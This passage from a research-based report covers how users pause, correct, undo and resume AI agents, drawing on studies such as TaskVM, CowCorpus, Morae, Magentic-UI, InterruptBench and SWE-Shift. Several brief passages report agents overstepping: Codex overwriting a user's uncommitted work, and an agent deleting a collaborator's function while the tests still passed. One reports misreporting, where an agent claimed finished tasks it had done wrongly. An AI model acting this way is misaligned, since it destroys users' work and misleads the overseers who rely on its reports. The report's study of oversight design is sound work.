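So far the harness has detected the change itself, but a user can also press Pause. Whether that stops an action depends on how far the action has progressed. Suppose the harness commits to the click on Submit at 5.85 seconds and the browser receives it at 5.95. A pause at 5.8 seconds can stop the click, but a pause at 5.9 may not, even though the form still looks unsubmitted on the user's screen.

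If the model is still working, the harness can ignore its reply. Cancelling the request isn't enough, because part of the reply may already be on its way. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Serving a Revisable World* using vLLM, software that runs language models on servers. After they cancelled 18 requests, 170 tokens (pieces of text) still arrived in total. In another test, a replacement request waited 3.21 seconds before the server could stop the old work.

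Zhang and colleagues solve this by numbering each version of a plan. When the plan changes, the system first invalidates the old version so that nothing from it can take effect, then cleans up and keeps any work that is still useful. A harness can do the same with clicks. If a pause changes the plan from version 7 to version 8, the harness rejects any action still numbered 7. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on model output and memory, not on a desktop.

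The harness may also be partway through a batch of actions when the pause arrives. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends that the model write code to operate the interface, and one call can include loops and conditions. The model could then enter 20 receipts and click Submit with a single decision. For Pause to work, the harness has to check the version number before each click or keystroke inside that code, not just before the code starts.

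Once the application has received the action, there is nothing left to pause. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists effects that no interruption can undo, including sent messages, orders, payments and changed records. Even an earlier stop can be incomplete:

- Stopping the model leaves the instructions it has already issued in effect.
- If someone cuts off access to a tool, the program may try again or find another route.
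- If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere.

Different companies often control these points. The EU's AI Act requires a system to "come to a halt in a safe state". Whether an agent has reached that state depends on which parts stopped and what they preserved.

The harness should show the user what the pause did not stop, as it should when an upload is still running. For example, it could display "Paused, claim already submitted".

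### Can the agent undo what it did?

If the claim has gone, the user will want to get it back. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for recovering from an agent's mistakes. Beside the live application, TaskVM displays what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the screen currently shows.

When the user pauses, TaskVM stops at the boundary of the current step. If the user then revises the task, it raises a version number and discards any action the model proposed under the old one, much like the system for model servers. It does not reverse actions it has already sent. For those, it sorts what the agent did into three groups:

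- **Reversible:** the agent can restore the earlier state, for example by clearing a draft field or unticking a box before submission.
- **Compensatable:** the agent can counteract the effect but not erase it, for example by sending a cancellation after a wrong announcement.
- **Irreversible:** nothing in the interface can restore the earlier state, as with a completed payment.

Before a rollback, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore and marks the effects it cannot compensate for. It could probably compensate for a submitted expense claim if the company lets employees withdraw claims.

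The pause worked in all 36 automated test tasks, but TaskVM restored the earlier state in only 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two ordinary agents never restored it, in 3 and 5 trials respectively, because they had no command for doing so. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of these agents. In a separate stress test, 17 of 18 tasks succeeded, and the other was a rollback that failed because of a race between a signing window and the confirming click.

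Yang and colleagues also compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study of 37 people. Participants felt better able to stop and redirect the agent with TaskVM (5.68 out of 7, compared with 4.43). Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times in TaskVM, while two used it a total of four times in the chat interface. But the agent's actions were recordings, so the study measured what people felt and tried, not whether they could recover from a live agent's mistakes. With both interfaces, participants intervened correctly in only 12 of 35 scored cases.

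People also took a long time to step in. The median was 85.3 seconds with TaskVM and 65.7 seconds with chat, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that takes 6 seconds per step could complete ten more steps in 65.7 seconds. The agent should stop as soon as the user starts to intervene and stay paused while they work out what to change.

Undo can also damage the user's work. Suppose the agent enters a taxi fare of 48, and the user corrects it to 84 and later rolls back the agent's last ten minutes of work. If the agent restores the field to its original empty state, the correction is lost. TaskVM plans a rollback from the agent's past actions and marks a conflict when someone else has changed a value. A rollback needs the same check as a click. If the field no longer contains what the agent entered, the agent should leave it alone and ask.

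## When users step in and when the agent should ask: CowCorpus and Magentic-UI

An agent should ask often enough that the user doesn't have to catch every mistake, but not so often that answering is nearly as much work as filling in the form. To find the right moments to ask, some researchers have studied when people step in on their own and trained models to predict it. Others have built agents that look for decisions the user should make, even if the user would never have stepped in.

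### Five seconds to object

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chrome extension whose agent shows each action before carrying it out. It highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can reject the action, or pause the agent, work on the page, and press a button to let the agent resume.

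After a rejection, CowPilot records what the user does on the page. A language model removes irrelevant activity and rewrites the rest in the same format as the agent's actions. When the agent resumes, its history includes the user's steps, much as in Bytebot's takeover log.

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, with two models:

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent steps | Human steps |
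|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With the stronger model, people took about one step per task instead of ten. With the weaker one, they took nearly half the steps and finished fewer tasks than they did alone. The users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well and had more reason to watch closely than an office worker with other things to do.

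### Why people stepped in

The same research group then recorded how other people used CowPilot. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recruited 20 people aged 20 to 30, each of whom did 20 web tasks with the agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and each person chose the other ten. The 400 recorded sessions make up the CowCorpus dataset.

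On the standard tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps, but the paper gives a total of 1,476. The averages fit the percentages in the paper, so the total is probably wrong.

People gave three main reasons for stepping in:

- **The agent made a mistake or got stuck.** In one case it chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
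- **The agent did something the user didn't want.** Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes the user had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realized this only when the agent picked one.
- **The page was too difficult for the agent.** People took over for CAPTCHAs, complicated menus and parts of pages that failed to load. Some stopped the agent in advance because it had gone wrong on the same task before.

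CowCorpus used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so users probably step in less often to correct them. Users will still step in to express preferences, because even a perfect agent can't know which toothpaste someone wants.

The five-second previews also took time, about 35 of the agent's 93 seconds per standard task if every preview ran to the end. Participants were neutral on average (4.05 on a seven-point scale) about whether they had finished faster than they would have without CowPilot.

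### Four ways of working with the agent

Guo and colleagues calculated four measures for each person. They count an unbroken run of human steps as one intervention.

- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by all steps.
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Position** is how far into the task the human steps came on average, from 0 to 1.
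- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again.

Suppose a session has ten steps and the user takes steps 4, 5 and 10. That makes two interventions, so the frequency is 2/10, or 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or 0.43, and the position is (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3, or 0.63. The agent acted again after step 5 but not after step 10, so the handback rate is 0.5. A weakness of the handback rate is that a user who only clicks the final button counts as having kept control, although there was nothing left to hand back.

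A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | Interventions | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Few, usually late | The user tends to keep it and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Many, fairly late, with many human steps | User and agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Almost none | The agent works to the end |
| Collaborative | Selective, earlier and short | The user consistently gives it back |

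With twenty people in four groups, one or two unusual people can determine what a group looks like. The researchers also told the algorithm to find four groups, so it would have found four even if people varied gradually. The handback rate could still help choose settings for an individual user. An agent that resumes automatically after ten seconds without user input might suit a collaborative user, but it would annoy a takeover user who had stopped to think.

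### Predicting the next intervention

CowCorpus records the steps at which people intervened, so Guo and colleagues could train a model to predict interventions. Before each agent action, the model receives the steps so far, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action. It then outputs whether the agent should ask the user or continue.

The researchers trained two open-weight models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 steps from other sessions. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to learn from. They also tested several commercial models without training them, and two simple policies, one that never asks and one that always asks.

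People intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Policy | Interventions predicted, of 37 | Needless questions, of 214 other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 | 188 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 |

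Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy, for example, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But a program that never asks also reaches 85.3%, because people don't intervene at most steps. The trained model missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and when it did ask, it was right half the time.

Accuracy treats a question one step too early as no better than a question ten steps too early. Guo and colleagues therefore introduced a timing score, which they calculate for each real intervention:

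score = *σ*(*c* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²) / *σ*(1)

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicted the intervention at the right step and 0 if it didn't. For each earlier false alarm, *d* is how many steps before the intervention it came. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. One false alarm lowers that score to 0.94 if it came one step before the intervention and to 0.42 if it came three steps before.

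The trained Gemma model scored 0.303, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.293 and always asking 0.151. With only 37 interventions in the test, the difference between the first two means little. By the published formula, a model that never asks should get 0.68 (0.5/0.73), but Guo and colleagues give it 0, so their calculation must include a rule the formula leaves out. The score also counts only false alarms that come before a real intervention, so needless questions don't lower it in sessions where the user never steps in.

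Guo and colleagues also trained a separate version of the smaller model for each of the three remaining styles. Each version did best on its own group, except the takeover version. Takeover users intervened only 11 times in 131 steps, and the hands-on version predicted their interventions better.

Guo and colleagues added the prediction model to CowPilot and called the result PlowPilot, which asks for the user's input only when it predicts that the user will step in. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new people tried it in a live study. Their ratings on six questions about effort, control, speed and similar matters were on average 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of CowPilot. The first version of the paper reported this increase as 26.5%.

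The agent itself had not changed, so people may well have liked being interrupted less. But the study had no control group. The 12 new participants had never used CowPilot, and the four who returned were probably among those who had liked it. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but a comparison of 12 people with four could easily miss one. More importantly, they did not report whether PlowPilot's users caught as many mistakes as CowPilot's did. A model that fails to predict most interventions interrupts people less, and they may enjoy that even as more errors get through.

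### Choices the user never notices

A model trained on past interventions can learn only from cases where somebody noticed a problem. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Morae* that people often miss problems. In a one-week field study, four blind or low-vision people gave a browser agent 638 requests, of which 576 were feasible. The agent reported finishing 484 of those but had done only 189 correctly.

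In 182 of the others, the agent had made a choice that belonged to the user. In 107 of these, the request was incomplete, such as a flight search without a date, and in the other 75, several options fitted it equally well. When one participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the rest. In interviews about a sample of tasks, the participants said that in 95% of such situations they had never realized there was a choice.

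Peng and colleagues built Morae to pause at these choices. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It identifies actions that would reveal what the user needs to know, such as sorting products by price, and carries them out first.
2. The model asks itself whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves something out, and answers its own questions.
3. If there is a real choice and the page shows enough to make it, Morae pauses. If there is a choice but too little information, it collects more. Otherwise it continues.

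When Morae pauses, it plays a tone and creates a small form with the options, which a screen reader can read aloud. It also shows which defaults will apply if the user changes nothing.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. The agent succeeded on those tasks if it paused at exactly the right step, and on the others if it finished without pausing. In the table, precision is the share of the agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses it made.

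| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when it wasn't | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions at every step, without the first stage | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Telling the model to pause when a choice was unclear hardly worked. Asking questions at every step caught more choices, but the agent often paused before the user had enough information to decide.

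Morae's overall success rate was 55.2%, slightly above Operator's 53.1%, but this lead depends on the mix of tasks. In the field study, only about 32% of feasible requests involved an unclear choice, and with that mix Operator would succeed at about 54% of tasks and Morae at 51%. Needless pauses can't fully explain why Morae did worse when no pause was needed, because the two had nearly the same precision. They also used different models. Operator's was trained by OpenAI to operate interfaces, whereas Morae used GPT-4o.

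Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with Morae, Operator and a plain browser agent:

| | Morae | Operator | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Time | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Rated usefulness, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

People's choices were also more varied with Morae. With the plain agent, they mostly ended up with the same option.

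If the times are per task, Morae took 43 seconds longer than Operator on each, or about six and a half minutes longer over nine tasks. People completed 1.6 more tasks with Morae, or about one for every four extra minutes. In the field study, a task took 217 seconds with a screen reader alone, so the extra time was reasonable for this group. It may not be reasonable for a sighted person, who can see three flavours at a glance. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses.

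*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a later study of blind people using desktop agents, reports that participants also wanted the agent to explain and ask before taking actions that are hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." But people who got stuck often wanted only to know where they were and what they could do next, without the agent taking over.

### Planning first, then sharing a browser

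*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) moves many of the questions to the start of the task. The system, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows the user a step-by-step plan before it acts. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't start until they accept it. For example, a user can say which shop to use before the agent spends ten minutes in the wrong one.

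The agent then works in a browser embedded in Magentic-UI's window, next to the chat. The user takes control as soon as they click or type in that browser. The interface confirms this and asks them to tell the agent about any changes. Unlike CowPilot, Magentic-UI relies on the user's message to explain what happened. The browser has its own logins, as Operator's did, so the user's ordinary work stays outside it.

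The agent pauses in four situations:

- The request is unclear, or the plan has to change.
- It is stuck, for example at a CAPTCHA, and its other attempts have failed.
- It needs a website that isn't on the user's list of allowed sites.
- It is about to do something that may be hard to undo.

For the last case, developers label every type of action in advance. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. A click can be harmless or serious, so a second model decides for each click whether the agent should ask.

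Mozannar and colleagues based the agent's instruction about asking for help on what they found by trying out the system. They wanted the agent to interrupt as little as possible, but had no data on when it should. CowCorpus was a later attempt to provide such data.

**Simulated users.** The Magentic-UI paper tested the value of asking the user for help on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. A language model played the user. It was either a stronger model than the agent's or the same model with a human-written plan for solving the question.

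| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With an informed user | 51.9% | 10% |

The informed user raised the score by the equivalent of about 35 questions, but the agent asked for help in only about 16, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan, and it supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound because real people can step in at any time. But real people don't usually have a worked solution, and they get tired of answering questions.

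Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, with all three tasks running at once. Eight took over or adjusted the work because the agent was slow, and about as many did so because it seemed to have made errors. In CowCorpus, slowness was not among the main reasons for stepping in, although participants also had to wait for the agent.

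Six of the 12 participants found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three disliked having to accept a new plan right after asking for the change themselves. But when their request was vague, five wanted the agent to ask more questions, such as what their budget was for a restaurant. Two preferred to answer several questions at once.

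Some people noticed a problem but didn't step in. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another got five recipes instead of six and thought that was good enough. In a dataset like CowCorpus, steps like these would look the same as steps the user approved of, so a model trained on them would learn not to ask.

In the expense-form example, Magentic-UI would presumably click Submit at second 6, since the user has already approved it and is active outside the agent's browser. CowPilot would first highlight the button and give the user until second 11 to object.

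### Needless questions and missed ones

The CowCorpus test makes it possible to calculate which kind of agent is best. Suppose a missed intervention costs *r* times as much as a needless question. Measured in needless questions, the total cost over the 251 steps is:

- 37*r* if the agent never asks
- 29*r* + 8 with the trained Gemma model
- 16*r* + 74 with Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 214 if the agent always asks

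Never asking loses the least time if *r* is below 1. The trained model is best if *r* is between 1 and about 5, and Gemini is best if it is between about 5 and about 9. Above that, asking at every step loses the least time. With the earlier figures of 30 minutes for a mistake and one minute for an interruption, *r* is 30, so the agent should always ask.

Six out of seven questions would be needless, and users would soon approve them without reading, so the questions would no longer prevent mistakes. Estimating *r* for each action instead of each agent would avoid this. For sorting a list, *r* is well below 1, because the user can sort it again. For submitting a claim, it may be 30 or more. Magentic-UI's labels already make this distinction roughly, although half its test users would have put the shopping basket in the harmless category. Prediction is most useful for actions between these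 extremes, such as choosing a hotel category or filling in an optional field.

These estimates are approximate. A user who is watching can still step in when the model fails to predict it, so a missed prediction may take only a moment of their attention. If the user is in another window, it may waste the whole 30 minutes.

A harness that reacts to the mouse or keyboard detects that the user is doing something, although it may misjudge why. It can only react if the user has noticed the problem and has time to act. Predicting when the user will step in lets the agent alert them before they give any input, even if they are looking elsewhere, but the predictions are often wrong.

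Given a weak prediction that the user may object, the harness could highlight the next action for five seconds instead of one, or react to a smaller mouse movement, without asking a question. A false alarm would then delay the task by a few seconds without requiring the user's attention. Real input from the user should always take priority over the prediction. If the user reaches for the mouse, the agent should respond even when the model is confident that the user is satisfied.

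Other methods for deciding when to pause have been tested less with people. In *Toward Interactive Web Agents*, Sun and Kok (2025) use a statistical model to estimate whether the agent should continue or ask, and test it on simulated hotel bookings.

An agent that asks better questions is still in charge between them. *MAESTRO* (2026) makes this criticism of both CowPilot and Morae, in which the agent works by default and the user steps in only at certain points. That seems acceptable for the expense claim, since most people want to do as little of it as possible. The objection is more serious for tasks where people discover what they want along the way, such as planning a holiday.

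### How often people interrupt agents at work

Participants in these studies watched an agent for an hour or two at the researchers' request. The best evidence from everyday work comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users interrupted Claude in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let Claude act without any approvals also rose, from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

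*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, though the median turn lasted only 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt. They objected far more often once the agent had finished. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something didn't work. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less than Anthropic had reported. Developers who publish their logs may be unusual, and a language model classified the objections.

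People seem to intervene even less when the agent works elsewhere. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent. No human intervened in 58% of them. The rest typically involved two rounds of work between the developer and the agent, and many of the requests were small.

Programmers can wait to correct an agent because they can inspect a change before accepting it and return to an older version if necessary. But someone who finds a mistake in an expense claim after the agent has submitted it has to ask the finance department to send it back. The programming figures show how rarely people interrupt, and not whether late corrections are good enough for other work.

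Some users can't easily interrupt an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of 30 agents, and found that users of two of the five browser agents could not easily intervene until the agent had finished. Even with a good pause button, a person can only monitor so many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

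For someone running three agents, CowPilot's preview only adds a five-second delay. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a design for people who are mainly busy with something else. The user can open a view of the task at any time to check progress or change the goal, and the agent's requests for attention lead to that same view. An agent filling in several expense claims could leave each completed claim there, unsubmitted until the user approves it, and start on the next. The user could then check all the claims at once, and a missed request would only delay that claim.

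## Picking up after the user has changed something: InterruptBench and coding agents

When a user corrects an expense claim and returns it to the agent, the agent's history still contains the old figures. Magentic-UI relies on the user to describe the change in a message, and Bytebot logs the user's clicks and keystrokes. Either way, the agent has to update the rest of its work to match, and it often fails even after a clear message.

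### A new instruction halfway through the task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, present InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks in which the user changes the request while the agent is working. The tasks involve a forum, an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a code-hosting site and a map. Zou and colleagues had a language model split each original task into a first request and a later message, then checked by hand that the agent needed the message to get the right answer. There are three kinds of message:

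- An addition supplies a detail that was missing from the first request.
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date.
- A retraction drops a condition, such as an unnecessary filter.

The agent first carries out the original request to the end, so the researchers know how many actions it takes. They then replay the run up to 60% of its length, insert the message and let the agent continue. The web page stays as the agent left it.

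They tested six models released in 2025. The table shows success rates for additions, calculated from the paper's counts, and the average change in output tokens compared with a run without the message.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Extra tokens: addition | Extra tokens: revision | Extra tokens: retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | +138 | −785 | −1,061 |
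| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +671 | −202 | −137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | +1,699 | −204 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +186 | −49 | −330 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +38 | −99 | −156 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | +89 | +1,146 | −287 |

Opus solved about 50% of the addition tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within thirty. The other models' success rates also levelled off after about ten actions. An agent that is still working long after that point has probably gone wrong, so a harness could then check with the user.

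Additions made the models write more (44% more for Haiku), although they took about as many actions as before. Revisions and retractions usually saved output tokens, because without the message the agent spent longer on the wrong request. These figures leave out input tokens, which also cost money.

The comparison runs never received the missing information, so they show that the message helped, but not how many of Opus's failures came from the interruption and how many from tasks it could not have done anyway.

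It is also unclear whether agents find it harder to handle a late change than an early one. Opus scored higher when the message came 80% of the way through (57%) than when it came at 20% (47%), while Sonnet scored slightly lower at 80% (42%) than at 20% (47%). Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models handle late messages badly, but the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical from the 40% mark onwards, which looks like a copying error.

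### The old starting point in the form

In one of the map tasks, the agent accepts a change but still gets the answer wrong. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive. The agent opens the directions page, enters Pittsburgh Downtown as the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh.

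In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the "From" field. The page still shows the times for the route from Downtown, and the agent reports the difference between them. In the successful run, it replaces the text in the field and has the site recalculate both routes before answering.

The message reached the agent but not the map site, so the site kept the agent's earlier entries, and the results it had calculated from them, until the agent changed those entries. An expense claim can fail in the same way. If the user writes "the hotel bill was in Swiss francs, not euros", the agent has to change the currency field and check every amount that depends on it, not just mention francs in its closing summary.

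### When nobody mentions the change

InterruptBench covers the easier situation, in which the user describes the change and never touches the page. Coding agents often get no description, because they work in the same files as the programmer, who may fix a line without mentioning it. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes by the user in 59% of the sessions in SWE-chat, the collection of developers' logs.

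Tan and colleagues tested how agents respond by having a program edit the code while the agent was fixing a bug. The edits averaged seven lines and looked plausible, but they conflicted with the fix the agent was supposed to make. Each came with a message written in the user's voice. Across nine models and 200 tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B from 57.2% to 40.7%.

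They also tested four of the models without announcing the edits. Announcing the edit helped only GLM 5.1, which lost 1.5 points instead of 4.0. MiniMax M2.7 lost 12.0 points with the announcement and 9.5 without it. A difference of a point or two is only a few of the 200 tasks, but there is no sign that announcing the edit solves the problem.

In 63% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent had left the conflicting code in place. Opus 4.8 rarely did this (17%) and more often replaced the user's code with another wrong fix (38%). Edits compatible with the task made almost no difference, so agents can evidently continue from code that someone else has changed. They have trouble when the new code contradicts the task.

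The simulated user in these tests is always wrong, and only the final program is graded. An agent that deferred to the user's edit or stopped to ask would presumably fail, although either could be right in real work.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and more kinds of change. They stopped an agent partway through a programming task, saved the full state, and continued from there twice, once with nothing changed and once with a change that mattered to the task. All 17 agents did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded 67% of the time without a change and 25% with one. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 62% of the time without a change and 18% with one.

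Agents did best when a person had changed the code. Fable 5.1 scored 61% on changes to the user's own implementation, and Astra scored 57% on indirect changes by a collaborator. No agent scored above zero when a tool or login session changed, or when information it had gathered earlier went out of date. An agent that reopens a file can see a changed line, but an outdated test result looks the same as a current one.

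Strict scoring probably explains part of those zeros. An agent has to pass every check, including checks that it looked at the current information before finishing. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to the current information, then edited the code without consulting it again. The attempt failed even though the program passed its original tests.

In a less excusable case, a collaborator had added a function to Django, a toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.6 Sol first used the function, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed because nobody had written a test for the collaborator's work. An agent that relies on tests to check for damage will miss this kind of loss.

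### Stop and ask, or work around it

OpenAI has published the instructions it gives its Codex models about changes they did not make. These instructions have shifted a good deal:

| Prompt | What Codex should do about an unexpected change |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Stop immediately and ask the user |
| Starter prompt in the guide for GPT-5.3-Codex | The same, but also prefer action to questions |
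| A version that appears to be later | Assume the user or a program made it, and stop only if it directly conflicts with the task |
| The version after that | Work with the change, and ask only if it makes the task impossible |

The first comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) and the second from OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*. The last two appear side by side in Diffchecker's *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous and undated comparison. The newer one is probably the GPT-5.5 prompt, which OpenAI posted on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*.

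All four versions forbid Codex to undo the user's changes unless the user asks. Programmers keep old versions of their code in a tool called Git, which can reliably restore only what they have committed, meaning deliberately saved to its history. Work done since the last commit may exist in only one place. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Codex replaced such work with old code from the repository. The user had no backup, and none of Git's recovery commands helped. This is one person's account, but the loss it describes is severe enough to justify the rule.

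**Stopping at every unexpected change** protects the user's work and catches a change of mind early, but many changes don't matter. A formatter, which tidies the spacing in code, may rewrite a file each time the user saves it, and a test run may generate new files. The agent then stops to ask about them, possibly while the user is away and can't answer.

The rule also conflicted with another instruction in the same prompts. In the guide for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told the model not to end its turn with questions "unless truly blocked". A model that finds one strange line in an unrelated file is not blocked, yet this rule required it to stop. The 2025 prompt made an exception for unrelated changes, but only in the part about changes made before the model started working.

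**Working with the change** avoids these stops, and it suits a user who edits code all day alongside the agent. It works badly when the task is still possible but no longer worth doing. Suppose a programmer asks Codex to speed up the export of expense claims, then removes the export button because the company is moving to another system. Codex can still make the export faster, so under the newest of the four rules it has no reason to ask, and it would finish a function that nobody can use.

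OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, which gives developers more general advice, covers this better. It has the model stop if the scope of the task changes significantly, if the user needs to make a decision, or before an irreversible or destructive action. Removing the export button would probably count as a change of scope, although the model would still have to recognise it as one.

Working around the user's changes is the better default for code, provided the harness first saves a copy of any uncommitted files. The copy removes the main danger, so the agent can ask only about changes that affect the purpose of the task. Web forms rarely keep earlier versions, so an agent that edits them should ask more readily.

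In the expense-form example, none of Codex's rules for unexpected changes would stop the click on Submit at second 6, because the form itself has not changed.

### Checking whether a file has changed

An instruction works only if the model detects the change. A harness can check for changes itself by recording the state of each file when the model reads it and blocking an edit if the file has changed since. In 2025, for example, Claude Code's editing tool returned an error if a file had changed since Claude last read it, and Claude had to read the file again before editing it.

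The reason is the same as for the expense claim that the user and the agent had open in two browsers. The model bases its edit on the text it last read, so if it writes the whole file, it erases anything the user has added since.

If the harness compares only modification times, formatters and file-syncing programs also trigger the check, even when they leave the text unchanged. Comparing the contents avoids some of these errors, but a formatter that moves a few spaces will still trigger the check, and the agent will have to read the file again.

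The check covers only the editing tool, so an agent with a terminal can still replace a file with a single command, and Codex may have done that to the forum user's project. It also covers only one file at a time. If the user renames a function in one file, the agent can still add a call to the old name in another file that nobody has changed.

Rereading the file satisfies the check even if the model doesn't take in what changed. The agents in SWE-Touch reached the user's code and often kept it anyway. A more useful error would show the change, for example "line 12 was 48 when you read it and is now 84".

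Preventing conflicting edits, where possible, is simpler than recovering from them. OpenAI advises Codex users not to let two sessions modify the same files. A user who wants to fix a mistake in a file the agent is editing cannot always follow similar advice, because waiting would leave the mistake in place.

### Whose change was it?

Comparing two versions of a file or a form shows what changed, but not who changed it. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an agent for Figma, a design program in which several people can edit the same page. The first version of the agent compared the page before and after each of its steps, without separating the user's edits from its own, so it sometimes misread or undid a designer's corrections. Of the ten designers in the study, those who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent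 was working and kept their ideas for the interview afterwards.

The second version, CLEO, adds three components. The first finds out what the user did while the agent was inactive. The second separates the user's actions from the agent's while both are working. The third updates the agent's plan, but only if the user's edits conflict with it or point in a new direction. Twelve designers using CLEO worked on the page alongside the agent in 34% of its 255 turns. Some finished a part of the page the agent had not reached yet, and others changed one element to show the agent what they wanted.

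The second study had different participants and longer tasks, so comparing the two does not show how much the new parts helped. The studies do suggest that wrongly attributing a change does harm beyond the lost edit. A user whose correction disappears once may not correct the agent again, and the agent then loses its best source of information about its mistakes.

CLEO also had to work out which edits concerned the agent's task. A designer who copies a half-finished heading to try another colour may want the agent to ignore the copy and continue with the original. If the agent treated every edit as an instruction, it would start recolouring the whole page.

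### Six steps for resuming

These cases suggest a procedure for an agent that gets a task back:

1. The harness discards any actions left over from before the takeover and reads the form or file again, including the parts that are off the screen.
2. It compares what it finds with a copy it saved when the user took over. The model's memory is not a good substitute, since the model may never have looked at some of the fields.
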